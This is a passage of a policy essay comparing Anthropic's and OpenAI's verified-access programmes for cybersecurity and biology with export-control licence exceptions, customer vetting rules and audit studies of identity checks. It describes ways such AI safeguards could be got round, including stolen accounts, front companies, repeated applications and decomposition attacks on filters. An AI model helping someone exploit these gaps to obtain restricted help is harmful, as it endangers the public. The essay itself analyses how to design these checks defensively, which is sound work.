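The exemption gives security teams a stronger model as well as fewer blocks. On Anthropic's test of rediscovering known vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6%, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. A team given only a less filtered Opus would therefore still have the weaker model, as teams outside Glasswing did before October.

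### Security work for clients

By default, approval in any tier covers only internal use, which means work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. Independent bug bounty research also counts as internal. To do work for customers, a company needs a further approval from Anthropic for each service or product, and it can apply only after it has the first approval. A penetration testing firm that has just been granted Red Team Access may therefore use it to test its own systems, but not its clients' systems.

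Anthropic sorts external uses by how much access the customer has to the model. In a managed service, the firm's staff use Claude, review the results and give the customer a finished report. In a constrained product, customers use software the firm built for defensive work, but they can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts applications for both, although a constrained product can have only Defense Access. It doesn't yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts, presumably because those customers would effectively have the exemption without having passed any check.

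Anthropic aims to decide on applications for client work in about one week. A new testing firm that applied for Red Team Access and then for a managed service would wait about three weeks before its first client job, if Anthropic met both targets. A named company officer must sign off the managed service application. A firm that serves customers without managed service approval breaks the programme's terms and can lose its exemption.

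Some defenders can benefit from the less filtered models without applying for an exemption. Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a customer's code and suggests patches for a person to review, runs on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic also offers open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models (Anthropic, 2026). Its Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which began on 8 October, sends engineers to work on site with the people who protect power grids, water systems and transport networks. The program also gives those people frontier models and research on threats. A maintainer who only wants a list of flaws to fix may find a scan more useful than direct access to the model.

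### Anthropic's programme for biologists

Anthropic announced its Life Sciences Verification Program in September 2026, alongside Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The programme is meant for laboratory scientists whose work Fable's biology filter still reroutes. Anthropic developed it with the US government and had already enrolled the first participants when it announced the programme. Mythos 5.1 was then available only to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic was working with the government to give more users access, both in the US and abroad. By the release of Mythos 5.2 in November, Anthropic was inviting life sciences researchers to apply.

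Participants get Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research and development, and all its other safeguards stay in place. In June, Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for approved biologists. The wording here is more cautious, so a virologist in the programme should expect a narrower filter.

The programme reportedly has two kinds of grant. A standard grant covers a team and needs renewal every year, while a high-risk grant covers a single project and needs renewal every six months. The September announcement doesn't mention either kind, list the accepted evidence, or give a target time for a decision.

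The gain over Opus is still small for protein design. In Anthropic's 24-hour test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6%.

### Daybreak, OpenAI's security programme

OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), published nine days after the launch of Glasswing, lists Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and Cloudflare among the first participants in its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Five of Glasswing's eleven outside partners are also on OpenAI's list, so some of the best-resourced defenders had access to two strong models. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits, and the first recipients included smaller security firms. It gave government testing bodies in the United States and Britain a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, so they could evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

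The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI accepts individuals who are at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and pass an identity check, though not in every region. It also requires them to protect their accounts with a hardware security key, a small physical device that proves who is logging in.

The hardware requirement guards against account theft. A passkey is a cryptographic credential that replaces a password, and many people keep theirs on a phone or in a password manager, which may copy it to other devices. OpenAI accepts only a hardware key whose credential cannot leave the device, and the key must send signed information about its model when the user registers it. Someone who steals a password or breaks into an online backup therefore can't use the exemption. The drawback is that a user who loses the key and has no other way to sign in needs a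 recovery code and must wait 48 hours. A user who has also lost the recovery codes may never get the account back.

Organisations go through a separate process with OpenAI's staff. OpenAI's help page doesn't list the evidence organisations need, so a testing firm can't check in advance whether it is likely to qualify. Anthropic publishes a list that lets firms check this.

OpenAI's tiers differ from Anthropic's mainly in which models they unlock. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not on Astra, which keeps its standard safeguards. OpenAI says it is working to change this. Red requires separate approval. It reduces refusals on Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra and makes an organisation eligible for GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised security model. The newer GPT-6 Cyber requires further approval, and organisations can use it only from network addresses that OpenAI has listed.

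Users also have to switch the exemption on. Programmers who use OpenAI's API have to name the Daybreak tier in their requests. Otherwise, Terra applies its standard safeguards, even for an approved organisation. This keeps the exemption away from work that doesn't need it, but a user who forgets the setting may think the refusals mean there is a problem with the approval.

Daybreak users may work only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI's usage policies still apply, and its systems may block, slow or reroute a request that looks risky or ambiguous. Membership doesn't change how long OpenAI keeps a customer's data, whereas Anthropic normally requires customers to let it retain their data in order to join.

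OpenAI gives no target time for a decision, saying only that the identity check may be quick and that the rest depends on a wider review. Support staff can't overturn a refusal or explain the checks behind it. Approved users can also lose access through no fault of their own. After an error in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue accounts, apologised and asked the holders to apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

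### OpenAI's three routes for biologists

Individuals can join OpenAI's security programme, but its biology programmes are for institutions. The broadest, Trusted Access for Biology Research, gives organisations access to the company's mainline models. On the application form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI asks for proof of the applicant's identity, affiliation and authority to apply on the organisation's behalf. The research must also fit the institution's mission. A university could easily show this for a vaccine project, but a software company new to virology would find it harder.

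These requirements help to explain why the Taiwanese virologist, who had only a personal account, could find no way to apply.

OpenAI permits a wide range of uses, including drug, vaccine and diagnostic development, genomics, public health, biosafety, regulatory work, supervised teaching and "diligence", the investigation of a life sciences company before a deal. Each customer may carry out only the activities described in its approved application. The customer promises to tell OpenAI within 24 hours about any suspected misuse or unauthorised access, and the form's conditions include controls against misuse by insiders and a named person to oversee access. OpenAI may suspend access at its discretion.

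The second route, the Life Science Research Special Access Program, is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with OpenAI. They ask their account representative for an application, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and the intended use. Approved institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but OpenAI still blocks anything related to weapons or other acute risks.

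The third route is for organisations that need OpenAI's most capable biology models for frontier research. OpenAI directs them to GPT-Rosalind, and they must request access separately.

A laboratory may struggle to tell which programme it needs. The application form for the first programme mentions GPT-Rosalind but not the Special Access Program, and OpenAI's page on the Special Access Program mentions neither the first programme nor GPT-Rosalind. Neither document gives a timeframe for decisions.

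### The programmes compared

| Programme | Who may apply | Main evidence | What approval unlocks | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business check, description of the work | Defensive security work on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet | Target of two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Proof of offensive security work, stricter account and device controls | Penetration testing and exploit development | Target of two weeks, currently longer |
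| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems, and a need that Red Team Access doesn't meet | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure | No target |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life sciences researchers | Not listed at launch | Mythos with safeguards for professional research | None given at launch |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | For individuals, an identity check and a hardware key | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and Luna | None given |
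| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval | Fewer refusals on Astra and Terra; GPT-5.6 Cyber | None given |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations | Identity, affiliation, authority to apply, a fitting research purpose | Mainline models for approved biology research | None given |
| OpenAI, Life Science Research Special Access Program | Selected institutions with a service agreement | Biosafety and security controls, intended use | More detailed answers in dual-use areas | None given |

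On the pages where they set out these terms, neither company reports how many people have applied, what share it approved or how long applicants waited. Anthropic publishes a two-day target for Defense Access but does not say how often it meets that target. In its guidance for the earlier version of the programme, Anthropic said it expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake, but it did not estimate how many.

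## Deciding what an exemption covers

A provider that grants exemptions has to decide how much work each one covers. A narrow exemption makes users ask for permission repeatedly, while a wide one lets a dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen account get help that the approved work doesn't require. Export officials face a similar choice. They can't examine every shipment, so they publish rules that exporters apply for themselves.

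### How exporters avoid asking each time

In the United States these rules are the Export Administration Regulations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. An exporter starts with the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code, a technical description and the reasons for control, such as national security or the spread of chemical and biological weapons. The exporter then checks whether an item controlled for those reasons needs a licence for the destination country, since it may need one for some countries but not others. Most ordinary commercial goods aren't on the list.

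If the item needs a licence, the exporter checks whether a licence exception applies. BIS's *Part 740* lists the exceptions and their conditions. Anyone who uses an exception thereby certifies that the sale meets its conditions, and must keep records of the transaction. For most exceptions, no official looks at the sale beforehand.

Licence exceptions save exporters a lot of waiting. According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*, the agency processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average. BIS's *License Exceptions and Other Authorizations* (2025) estimates that exporters using a single exception, Strategic Trade Authorization, complete about 20,500 pieces of paperwork a year, at roughly 70 minutes each.

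British officials also approve nearly all the exports they review individually. The Department for Business and Trade's *Strategic export controls licensing statistics* (2025) show that they issued 95% of the 2,867 standard individual licences they decided in the first three months of 2025. That suggests much of the review only delays lawful trade. However, exporters may not apply for sales they expect officials to refuse, and the prospect of a review may deter some bad buyers.

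### Encryption: more review for riskier products

Encryption was once hard to export, but it is now part of almost every phone and web browser. License Exception ENC deals with this range by requiring different amounts of review:

| Level of review | Examples | What the exporter does |
|---|---|---|
| None | Tools that a US company sends to its own foreign subsidiary | Exports without telling BIS |
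| Self-classification | Most ordinary products that contain encryption | Classifies the product, exports it at once and includes it in an annual report |
| Classification request | High-capacity network equipment, forensic tools, network penetration tools | Sends BIS the technical details, waits 30 days for many destinations and usually reports sales twice a year |

The middle level requires little of exporters, who have to report each product only once, in the year it is classified. BIS expects about 750 such reports a year. BIS's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) removed a 30-day wait for technical review that had applied to most mass-market encryption products. Anthropic's decision to let every user look for software vulnerabilities was a comparable change.

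Even at the strictest level, the exporter may go ahead if BIS raises no objection within 30 days, although BIS can pause the deadline to ask for more information. By contrast, an applicant for a verified exemption from an AI company's filter stays blocked for as long as the company doesn't respond. Automatic approval after a deadline would put pressure on the company to decide, but it would be reckless for the most dangerous subjects, because an overworked reviewer could let someone through by being late.

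ENC also distinguishes between kinds of security work, much as Anthropic does. After the review, tools for advanced vulnerability analysis and digital forensics can go to any end user outside the embargoed countries. According to BIS's *License Exception ENC*, penetration tools that can attack or disrupt a network can go to any user in a published list of favoured countries, but elsewhere only to users outside government. Export officials worry about foreign governments, so outside the favoured countries a private company can get these tools more easily than a state agency can. In Anthropic's Red Team Access, by contrast, government teams have slightly less to prove than private ones.

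ENC also requires a new review when a product's cryptographic functions change, but not when the maker only fixes bugs or renames it. An AI provider could treat new models the same way, carrying an exemption over to the next version unless that version is much more capable in the exempted subject. In that case, the provider would reconsider who should have the exemption.

### Trusted countries and named products

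Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) depends mainly on the destination. BIS created it for places that pose "relatively low risk" (BIS, *Export Control Reform Initiative*, 2011). *License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA)*, the current text in the online federal regulations (eCFR), divides these places into two groups. Countries in the first group can receive items that the United States controls for any of six reasons, including national security and chemical or biological weapons. Countries in the second can receive only some of the items controlled solely for national security.

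The exporter must tell the buyer the item's classification on the control list and get a signed statement from the buyer. One statement can cover repeat shipments of the same items between the same parties.

STA excludes the most dangerous items even when the destination is trusted. It excludes every item listed because of chemical weapons and nearly every item listed because of missiles. It also excludes the listed viruses and bacteria, genetic material from them, and the technology for making them. A vaccine laboratory in a friendly country can therefore receive many sensitive goods under STA, but not a listed pathogen it wants to study.

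Some military items have to qualify one product at a time. Anyone can ask for a product to be made eligible, and the Commerce, Defense and State departments must all agree. They consider whether the product gives the United States a critical military or intelligence advantage, and whether buyers can already get it outside close allied countries. One entry in BIS's *9x515 and “600 series” Items Determined to be License Exception STA Eligible* (2021) covers two numbered models of a diver propulsion device.

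When the departments approve a product, BIS publishes the decision, and other exporters of that product can rely on it. AI companies don't do this with their exemptions. If a provider decides that verified vaccine companies can safely get help with a certain task, it could publish that decision too. The next company would then only have to prove that it belonged to the group.

### What an exception cannot release

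A separate set of rules, the eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions*, limits every exception. Some restrictions depend on the item. For example, exporters can't use an exception to ship equipment that is mainly useful for secretly intercepting communications, unless it is for a US government agency. Others depend on the destination, such as Iran or North Korea, where an exception works only if the sanctions rules name it. Others depend on the parties to the sale. If any party is on the Unverified List, which names companies whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm, the exporter can't use any exception, even if the item is harmless.

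The government can also withdraw an exception without notice, and can order a ship that has already sailed to unload at the next port. An AI company can withdraw an exemption just as quickly, but it cannot take back answers it has already given.

Listing the prohibitions in one place makes the exceptions easier to write, because none has to repeat them. Anthropic's security programme similarly uses one list of forbidden work for all three tiers.

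### Information that is already public

Under the regulations, BIS does not control most published technology or software, meaning anything that anyone can get without restrictions on passing it on, whether from a library, an open conference or a public website. It also does not control the results of fundamental research, which is research in science, engineering or mathematics that scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The researchers must intend to publish and be free to do so. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research still qualifies even if no journal accepts it.

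The exclusion covers the results of research but not everything used to produce them. If a company gives a university controlled technology for an experiment, that technology stays controlled even if the scientists publish everything they find. The results also become controlled if the researchers decide to keep them secret.

BIS makes an exception to this principle for certain computer files for making guns. It keeps control of these files even when someone has posted them online, if they are ready to load into a machine tool or 3D printer. A reader might be able to work out the same design from public documents, but with the file they don't have to. An AI provider that adopts the principle, and answers any question whose answer is already in the public literature, may need a similar exception.

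An AI model can collect facts scattered across published papers, correct their errors and turn them into instructions for a particular user's equipment. Those instructions may help an attacker far more than any of the original papers. A provider should therefore ask how much an answer adds to what the user could find and use without it. This is harder to judge than whether a paper is public, and the amount changes as search tools and open-weight models improve.

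### General licences in Britain and the European Union

Britain's nearest equivalent to a licence exception is the open general export licence. The government publishes the licence, and an exporter who registers to use it can make any number of shipments that meet its terms. Officials learn from registration who is relying on the licence and whose records they may want to inspect. Exporters whose trade doesn't fit a general licence can seek an open individual licence, which covers many shipments by one named company, or a standard individual licence, which normally covers a set quantity of goods for a particular recipient.

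The European Union's general export authorisations show that governments can limit an authorisation in very different ways. These authorisations apply in every member state, and exporters tell their national authority that they are using one. EU001 covers most listed dual-use items, but only for exports to close partners such as Japan and Canada. EU004 covers goods that travel to an exhibition or fair and then come back. EU007 lets a company share certain software and technology with other companies in its group for commercial product development.

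An AI provider could use the British tiers almost unchanged. Every registered security firm might get help with malware analysis on published terms. A firm that develops exploits would need an approval covering its own team, and a test attack on a live power grid would need an approval covering only that test.

### The choices behind each exemption

Most of these rules draw their boundary around an item, a user, a destination or a purpose:

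| Boundary | In export control | In an AI exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Two models of diver propulsion device | One type of task, such as malware analysis |
| User | A US company's foreign subsidiary | A named team |
| Destination | The two groups of countries under STA | Use from approved network addresses |
| Purpose | Development of new products within a company group | The activities in an approved application |

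Destination is the weakest of the four limits for AI. Customs officers can stop a crate at a border, but a user can disguise where a request comes from and send the answer anywhere. Limiting an exemption by purpose suits lawful work better, but a filter that reads only text can't easily enforce that limit.

Boundaries around items are the easiest to enforce if someone can measure them. One of ENC's stricter rules applies to network equipment that carries at least 250 megabits of encrypted data per second, and two engineers who test the same device should agree on whether the rule applies. No such number separates ordinary virology from dangerous virology, so the provider has to describe the task in words and train a classifier to recognise it. When the classifier makes a mistake, the exemption allows a task it should exclude or blocks one it should cover.

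Exemptions in DNA synthesis can be limited to specific items with unusual precision. Companies that make DNA to order can screen each order for sequences from dangerous organisms. SecureDNA, a free screening system, supports exemption certificates for laboratories that have permission to work with such material. Each certificate lists what its holder may order, and an order for a pathogen not on the list still triggers the screen. This works because software can compare genetic sequences, which is much easier than deciding whether a question in English belongs to an approved type of research.

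The provider must also choose between self-certification and approval in advance. Self-certification is quick, and exporters have strong reasons to take it seriously because BIS imposed about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, including $95 million on one software company. An AI provider can close an account and perhaps sue for breach of contract, but it can't fine anyone or send them to prison. It should therefore accept a user's word only for tasks where a lie would do limited damage.

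Exemptions also differ in how long they last and how much they allow. One US licence exception covers a single shipment up to a dollar limit that varies by item. Another lets scientists take some less sensitive equipment to Cuba for research in their own field, provided it stays under their control and generally returns within two years. An AI exemption could similarly cover a fixed number of requests, one project or a standing period. A limit on requests would reduce the harm from a stolen account, but a patient attacker could spread a dangerous project over several accounts, just as a buyer could split a large order into small ones.

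### A three-part rule for answers

For AI answers, these export rules suggest three groups. The provider would assign types of task to them before any user asks:

- **Open to all.** The answer adds little to what a harmful user could already find and use, or the worst likely harm is small.
- **Open to verified users.** The answer could help an attacker, but lawful work needs it, and checking the user reduces the risk enough to justify giving it.
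- **Open to nobody.** Hardly any lawful work needs the answer, or one wrongly approved user could do so much damage that no realistic check is good enough.

The provider should start with the last group, as export control does with its general bars. If a task is in that group, the user's credentials don't matter. For every other task, the provider should ask whether an unverified user could do serious harm with the answer, and require verification only if so.

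The middle group will be large and varied. Malware analysis and attacks on power grids could both belong in it, but the second needs much stronger checks, so Anthropic divides its security programme into tiers. The "nobody" group also has some exceptions. The ban on exporting interception equipment doesn't apply to US government agencies, and an AI company may let a government institute test abilities that it would never offer to a customer.

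### Two proposals for sorting requests

Wybitul builds the middle group from small pieces of knowledge. Export lists and biosafety rules usually name whole organisms or chemicals, which is too coarse for a question-and-answer system. Experts would instead divide work with a dangerous pathogen into parts, such as obtaining, growing and purifying it and using specialised equipment, then judge how often each part serves harmless and harmful ends. In Wybitul's example, basic knowledge of pathogens needs no check, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR need only the identity check, and the question about viral surface proteins needs the biosafety certificate.

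The system would look up the user's credentials and classify the model's answer. If an answer was classified as restricted with high confidence, the system would withhold it and show the user which check would unlock it. In a borderline case, it could let the model write the answer, but log and review it before the user saw it.

Wybitul estimates the inconvenience by imagining a crude system that requires verification for every question about pathogens. Such questions made up 0.85% of the total in a keyword search of topics in a million conversations with Claude. For comparison, Wybitul cites a mistaken refusal rate of about 0.5% for an existing set of classifiers. An identity check might cost under $2 per user.

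But like Anthropic's fallback rates, the 0.85% is an average over all users, and for a virologist the share could be close to 100%. The conversations also came from Claude's free and individual paid plans, which leaves out many companies and laboratories that use the model in other ways. The figure shows that verification would bother few members of the public, but it gives little information about the burden on the people who need exemptions.

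The choice of credentials is another weakness. A biosafety certificate shows that someone can handle dangerous material in a laboratory. An immunologist who works only on a computer may need the answer about surface proteins as much as anyone but have no reason to hold a certificate. Wybitul recognises that some countries don't offer equivalent certificates and suggests temporary manual approval for researchers there. The proposal also links real names to sensitive questions, which creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. When Wybitul wrote, nobody had tested whether a classifier could sort answers into such fine categories.

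Differential access is a cybersecurity strategy in which the developer first rates the model's overall hacking ability, from none to that of a well-resourced state, based on its highest score in any area. For a weak model, the developer *promotes* access, perhaps by releasing the model openly or paying defenders to adopt it. For a stronger one, it *manages* access by giving users more of the model's abilities the more it trusts them. For the most dangerous models, it *denies access by default* and makes exceptions for a few defenders.

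Unlike most filters, this strategy is based on who would benefit from access as well as who might abuse it. A company that writes widely used software is a good candidate because one fix protects all its customers. But a single rating sorts requests too coarsely. A model that can hack a bank can also check a programmer's code for simple mistakes, and denying access to the whole model by default would block both uses. Anthropic did roughly this with Mythos Preview, but with Fable 5 it filtered subjects instead of withholding the model.

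Differential access also tends to favour organisations that are already well protected, because they can keep a powerful model secure. A small hospital or water company may need help more, but attackers may find its access easier to steal. A provider can instead give such an organisation the results of a security scan while keeping control of the model, as Anthropic does with its free scans for open-source projects.

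### A vaccine maker's requests

Suppose a company that develops vaccines asks a provider for an exemption. The provider could sort the company's work like this:

| Type of task | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising published research on a disease | Open to all | Adds little to what a reader can already find |
| Designing clinical trials and writing regulatory documents | Open to all | Little use to an attacker |
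| Choosing which part of a pathogen a vaccine should target | Open to verified users | Central to the work, but also useful to someone trying to evade immunity |
| Growing a pathogen to make a live vaccine | Open to verified users | Necessary for some vaccines, but also for a weapon |
| Predicting whether new strains will escape a vaccine | Open to verified users | Helps keep vaccines effective, but could guide the design of a worse strain |
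| Making a pathogen spread more easily or resist existing vaccines | Open to nobody | The harm from one bad approval could be enormous |

Some laboratories have lawfully done the kind of research in the last row under government oversight, and the rule would deny them help with it. The first row also needs care, because a long series of requests for summaries could turn into a decomposition attack.

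An exemption for "biology" would cover far more than the company's three verified tasks. If the provider has 12 restricted categories in biology and the company has 200 employees with accounts, a company-wide exemption would create 2,400 permissions, one per category for each person. If 30 vaccine designers need two of the categories and 20 production scientists need one, the work requires only 80 permissions. The other 2,320 aren't needed for the vaccine, but a dishonest employee or someone who steals a password could exploit any of them. They might cover toxins or plant diseases that the company has never studied.

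An exemption for one named project can instead be too narrow. If a company is exempt for work on a vaccine against one strain and another starts to spread, its scientists may have to apply again when speed matters most. They may also need to compare the pathogen with its relatives, or explore several ideas before they have a project to name. Staff who test safety often work on many projects at once. The narrower boundary also may not stop much misuse, because it is rarely possible to tell from a question about growing a virus which project it is for, so the classifier would have to allow or block it without that information.

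A better exemption would cover the two teams, the tasks each one needs and a group of related pathogens. The company could add a new strain from that group by notifying the provider, much as encryption companies can fix bugs without a new review. The company would need new approval to add a different kind of pathogen or another restricted task. This would cut the number of permissions from 2,400 to about 80, and the scientists could respond to a new strain the same day.

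## Checking who the applicant is

Before a provider exempts the vaccine company's 50 scientists, it has to check that each applicant is who they claim to be, that they work for the company, and that the company does the lawful vaccine work it describes. Verification often merges these three checks.

A passport and a live selfie confirm only the applicant's identity. Someone who passes that check may have no connection with the company on the form, or may have left it last month. To confirm that the applicant works there, the provider needs something the employer controls, such as a company login that it cancels when people leave. Neither check detects a front company, because anyone can register a company and confirm their own employment. To guard against this, the provider also needs evidence of the work itself, such as a laboratory, past clients or a regulator's licence.

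An applicant can fail on any one of these points and pass on the others:

| Applicant | Is who they claim to be | Belongs to the organisation | Organisation's work is lawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief using an employee's stolen account | No | No | Yes |
| Former employee whose login still works | Yes | No | Yes |
| Founder of a front company | Yes | Yes | No |
| Freelance security researcher | Yes | Does not apply | Does not apply |

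An application form that requires an employer will exclude freelancers, so the provider has to judge them by their own work instead. A person who passes every check can still misuse the exemption, and the provider can catch this only through later monitoring.

### What exporters have to ask

American exporters mostly have to judge whether an order makes sense for the customer. In its "Know Your Customer" guidance, BIS tells them to look for red flags, which are abnormal circumstances suggesting that an item may be going to the wrong user or use. Without a red flag, an exporter can generally rely on the customer's statements and has no duty to verify them. If it sees one, it must ask about the end use, end user and destination, then reconsider everything it knows. The sale can go ahead if the answers explain the red flag. Otherwise, the exporter should drop the sale or submit the facts to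 BIS, for example in a licence application.

Exporters can't protect themselves by staying ignorant. BIS warns them not to "self-blind", for example by having sales staff tell customers not to discuss how they will use a product. BIS would usually count such a policy against the company in an enforcement case.

BIS lists 29 red flags, and several have plausible equivalents in an application for an AI exemption:

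| Red flag for an exporter | Possible equivalent for an AI provider |
|---|---|
| A small bakery orders several sophisticated lasers | A payroll company wants help writing exploits |
| The customer doesn't know how the product performs but still wants it | An applicant for virology access can't describe the planned experiments |
| The final destination is a freight forwarder | The applicant's business is reselling access to AI models |
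| An order for parts would service 100 machines in a country that has two | A firm with three testers asks for 60 accounts |
| A new customer shares senior managers with a blacklisted company | The people behind a new applicant ran an account that the provider closed |

Another flag, "little or no business background", applies to every start-up. Under the guidance, it is only a reason to ask questions, and a good answer resolves the concern. A provider that automatically rejected applicants because of it would be much stricter than BIS and would shut out honest new firms.

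In other respects, an AI provider should be stricter than an exporter. An exporter often negotiates with its customer and may install and maintain the machine it sells, so it has many chances to notice something odd. An AI provider may see only a web form, and a dishonest applicant who has read the list of red flags can fill it in without raising any. For riskier kinds of work, the provider should verify some facts even when nothing looks wrong.

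### Lists of names, and the companies behind them

Exporters also check their customers against the government's restricted-party lists. The Commerce Department's Entity List names organisations that need a licence for goods that other buyers in the same country may be able to get without one. The Treasury has a separate list of sanctioned people and organisations, and the government combines these and other lists in a searchable Consolidated Screening List. A match doesn't always rule out doing business. BIS (2024) noted in guidance for banks that its restrictions don't by themselves stop a party from receiving financial services, but recommended that banks weigh them heavily.

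Screening is cheap, but it catches only people and companies the government already knows about. A listed company can also buy through a subsidiary with a different name. In September 2025 BIS tried to close this gap with its Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed parties.

The compliance-data company Kharon explains how the rule counts ownership. If two listed companies own 35% and 15% of a third company, their shares add up to 50%, so the third company is restricted too. If the third company owns half of a fourth, the fourth is also restricted, even though the two listed companies' combined stake in it is only 25%. The rule would not automatically restrict a company in which listed parties hold 49%, even if they control it in practice, but BIS treats a significant minority stake as a red flag.

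The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). It was due to return a year later, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. In the meantime, according to the law firm Fenwick, the Commerce lists apply only to the names and addresses on them, while the Treasury keeps its own 50% rule for sanctioned parties. An exporter still can't knowingly sell to a subsidiary that is acting as a front.

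An AI provider that screens only the name on the application has the same gap. It could ask organisations to name their owners, at least for the higher tiers of access, and check those names as well.

### Approving a buyer in advance

Validated end-user status involves a much closer look at the buyer. BIS created it in 2007, and in its ordinary form it covers sites in China and India. BIS says officials consider factors including whether the applicant has worked exclusively on appropriate end uses, how well it has complied with US export controls, which companies it deals with, and its home government's export controls. Applicants must also agree in writing to on-site reviews by US officials, according to BIS's answers to common questions.

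The status applies to named sites and listed items, and sites in China may use the items only for civil purposes. The holder must promptly report any material change in what it told BIS. An applicant that fails to get the status can still receive goods under ordinary licences. AI providers could copy the last two rules. A laboratory with an exemption would report a new owner or a new line of research, and one that failed to get a standing exemption could still apply for a single project.

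Under BIS's *End-User Review Committee Procedures*, officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments must agree unanimously to grant a company validated end user status, but they can revoke it by majority vote. In 2024 the government extended the programme to data centres, using criteria that BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) describes as detailed and verifiable.

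The best-known holders lost their status in 2025. After the United States imposed controls on chipmaking equipment in October 2022, it let the South Korean companies Samsung and SK hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories. A year later it updated their validated status to continue the arrangement (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). BIS then decided that the programme was a loophole. *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (BIS, 2025) removed both companies' Chinese subsidiaries from the programme, along with a plant in Dalian that SK hynix had bought from Intel. Fortune (2025) reports that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC lost the same status for its plant in Nanjing.

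BIS expected the removals to produce 1,000 extra licence applications a year. It estimated the added paperwork at 495 hours, or about half an hour per application, not counting the time companies spend waiting for an answer. The government soon softened the change. The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* describes a new system of annual approvals. Kommersant's *Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов* (2026), a Russian newspaper report based on Reuters, reports that Samsung and SK Hynix still needed a licence every year in October 2026, which limited how far they could re-equip their Chinese plants.

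The factories had passed a demanding check, and BIS's notice did not accuse them of misusing anything. They lost their status apparently because the government had changed its mind about the policy. A verified AI user could lose access in the same way. BIS gave the chipmakers about four months' notice. The same period would be reasonable for a laboratory that has planned its research around an exemption, unless the provider suspects misuse.

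### Tests of whether checks work

Researchers and auditors have tested such checks by posing as customers. The largest test, Global Shell Games, looked at agents who set up companies for clients, including shell companies, which have no real business of their own and can hide who owns their money. International rules require these agents to identify the real owner.

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of two rounds. In the first, in 2010 and 2011, the researchers sent 7,146 requests to almost 3,800 agents and randomly varied how risky the supposed customer looked. Most requests got no reply. Among the agents who did reply, 22% asked for no identity document. An earlier summary, *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman), put the share who failed to demand proper identification at 48%, including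 those who asked for nothing. American agents did especially badly. Of their 660 replies, 324 were refusals, and 274 of the other 336 required no identification.

The agents also paid little attention to risk. Outside the United States, they offered a company without asking for any documents in response to 8.7% of requests from ordinary-looking customers and 8.9% from customers whose profile suggested corruption. They were somewhat more careful when the profile suggested terrorism, where the share was 5.4%. Telling them about the international rules made no significant difference. In a follow-up study, *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) formed shell companies with different risk profiles and asked banks around the world to open accounts for them. The banks were similarly insensitive to risk.

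A second round of requests to agents, in 2020 and 2021, showed no improvement, although many countries had tightened their rules. Agents made an offer without requiring identification in response to 10% of requests, up from 8.7%, and demanded certified identification in response to 5.6%, down from 9.7%. The researchers had searched for agents more thoroughly the second time, so the two groups of agents differ and the apparent decline in checks may not be real.

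When Britain began requiring companies to declare their real owners on its company register, it did not require proof, so companies could still list false ones. Findley and colleagues found an owner listed as Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". A registration number on an application for an AI exemption may therefore prove only that someone filled in a form to register a company.

Attackers can also keep trying until someone makes a mistake. If each check wrongly approves a share *q* of attackers, and the checks are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

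1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 60% with *q* at 8.7%, and still almost 10% with *q* at 1%. AI providers have an advantage over formation agents because only a few companies offer the strongest models and each can recognise a repeat applicant. A failed attempt then makes the next one harder, so the attempts are no longer independent. A provider that lets rejected applicants try again after a week, as Anthropic does, should compare each new application with the old ones.

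The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested the vetting of companies that apply to buy radioactive materials. Hospitals and factories need licences to buy certain radioactive materials that could also be used in a dirty bomb. GAO set up three fictitious companies in empty rented premises and applied for licences. The vetting worked in two cases. In the third, GAO got a licence, and sellers together agreed to supply enough material to be attractive for a dirty bomb. The rules did not specifically require those sellers to check the licence with the regulator.

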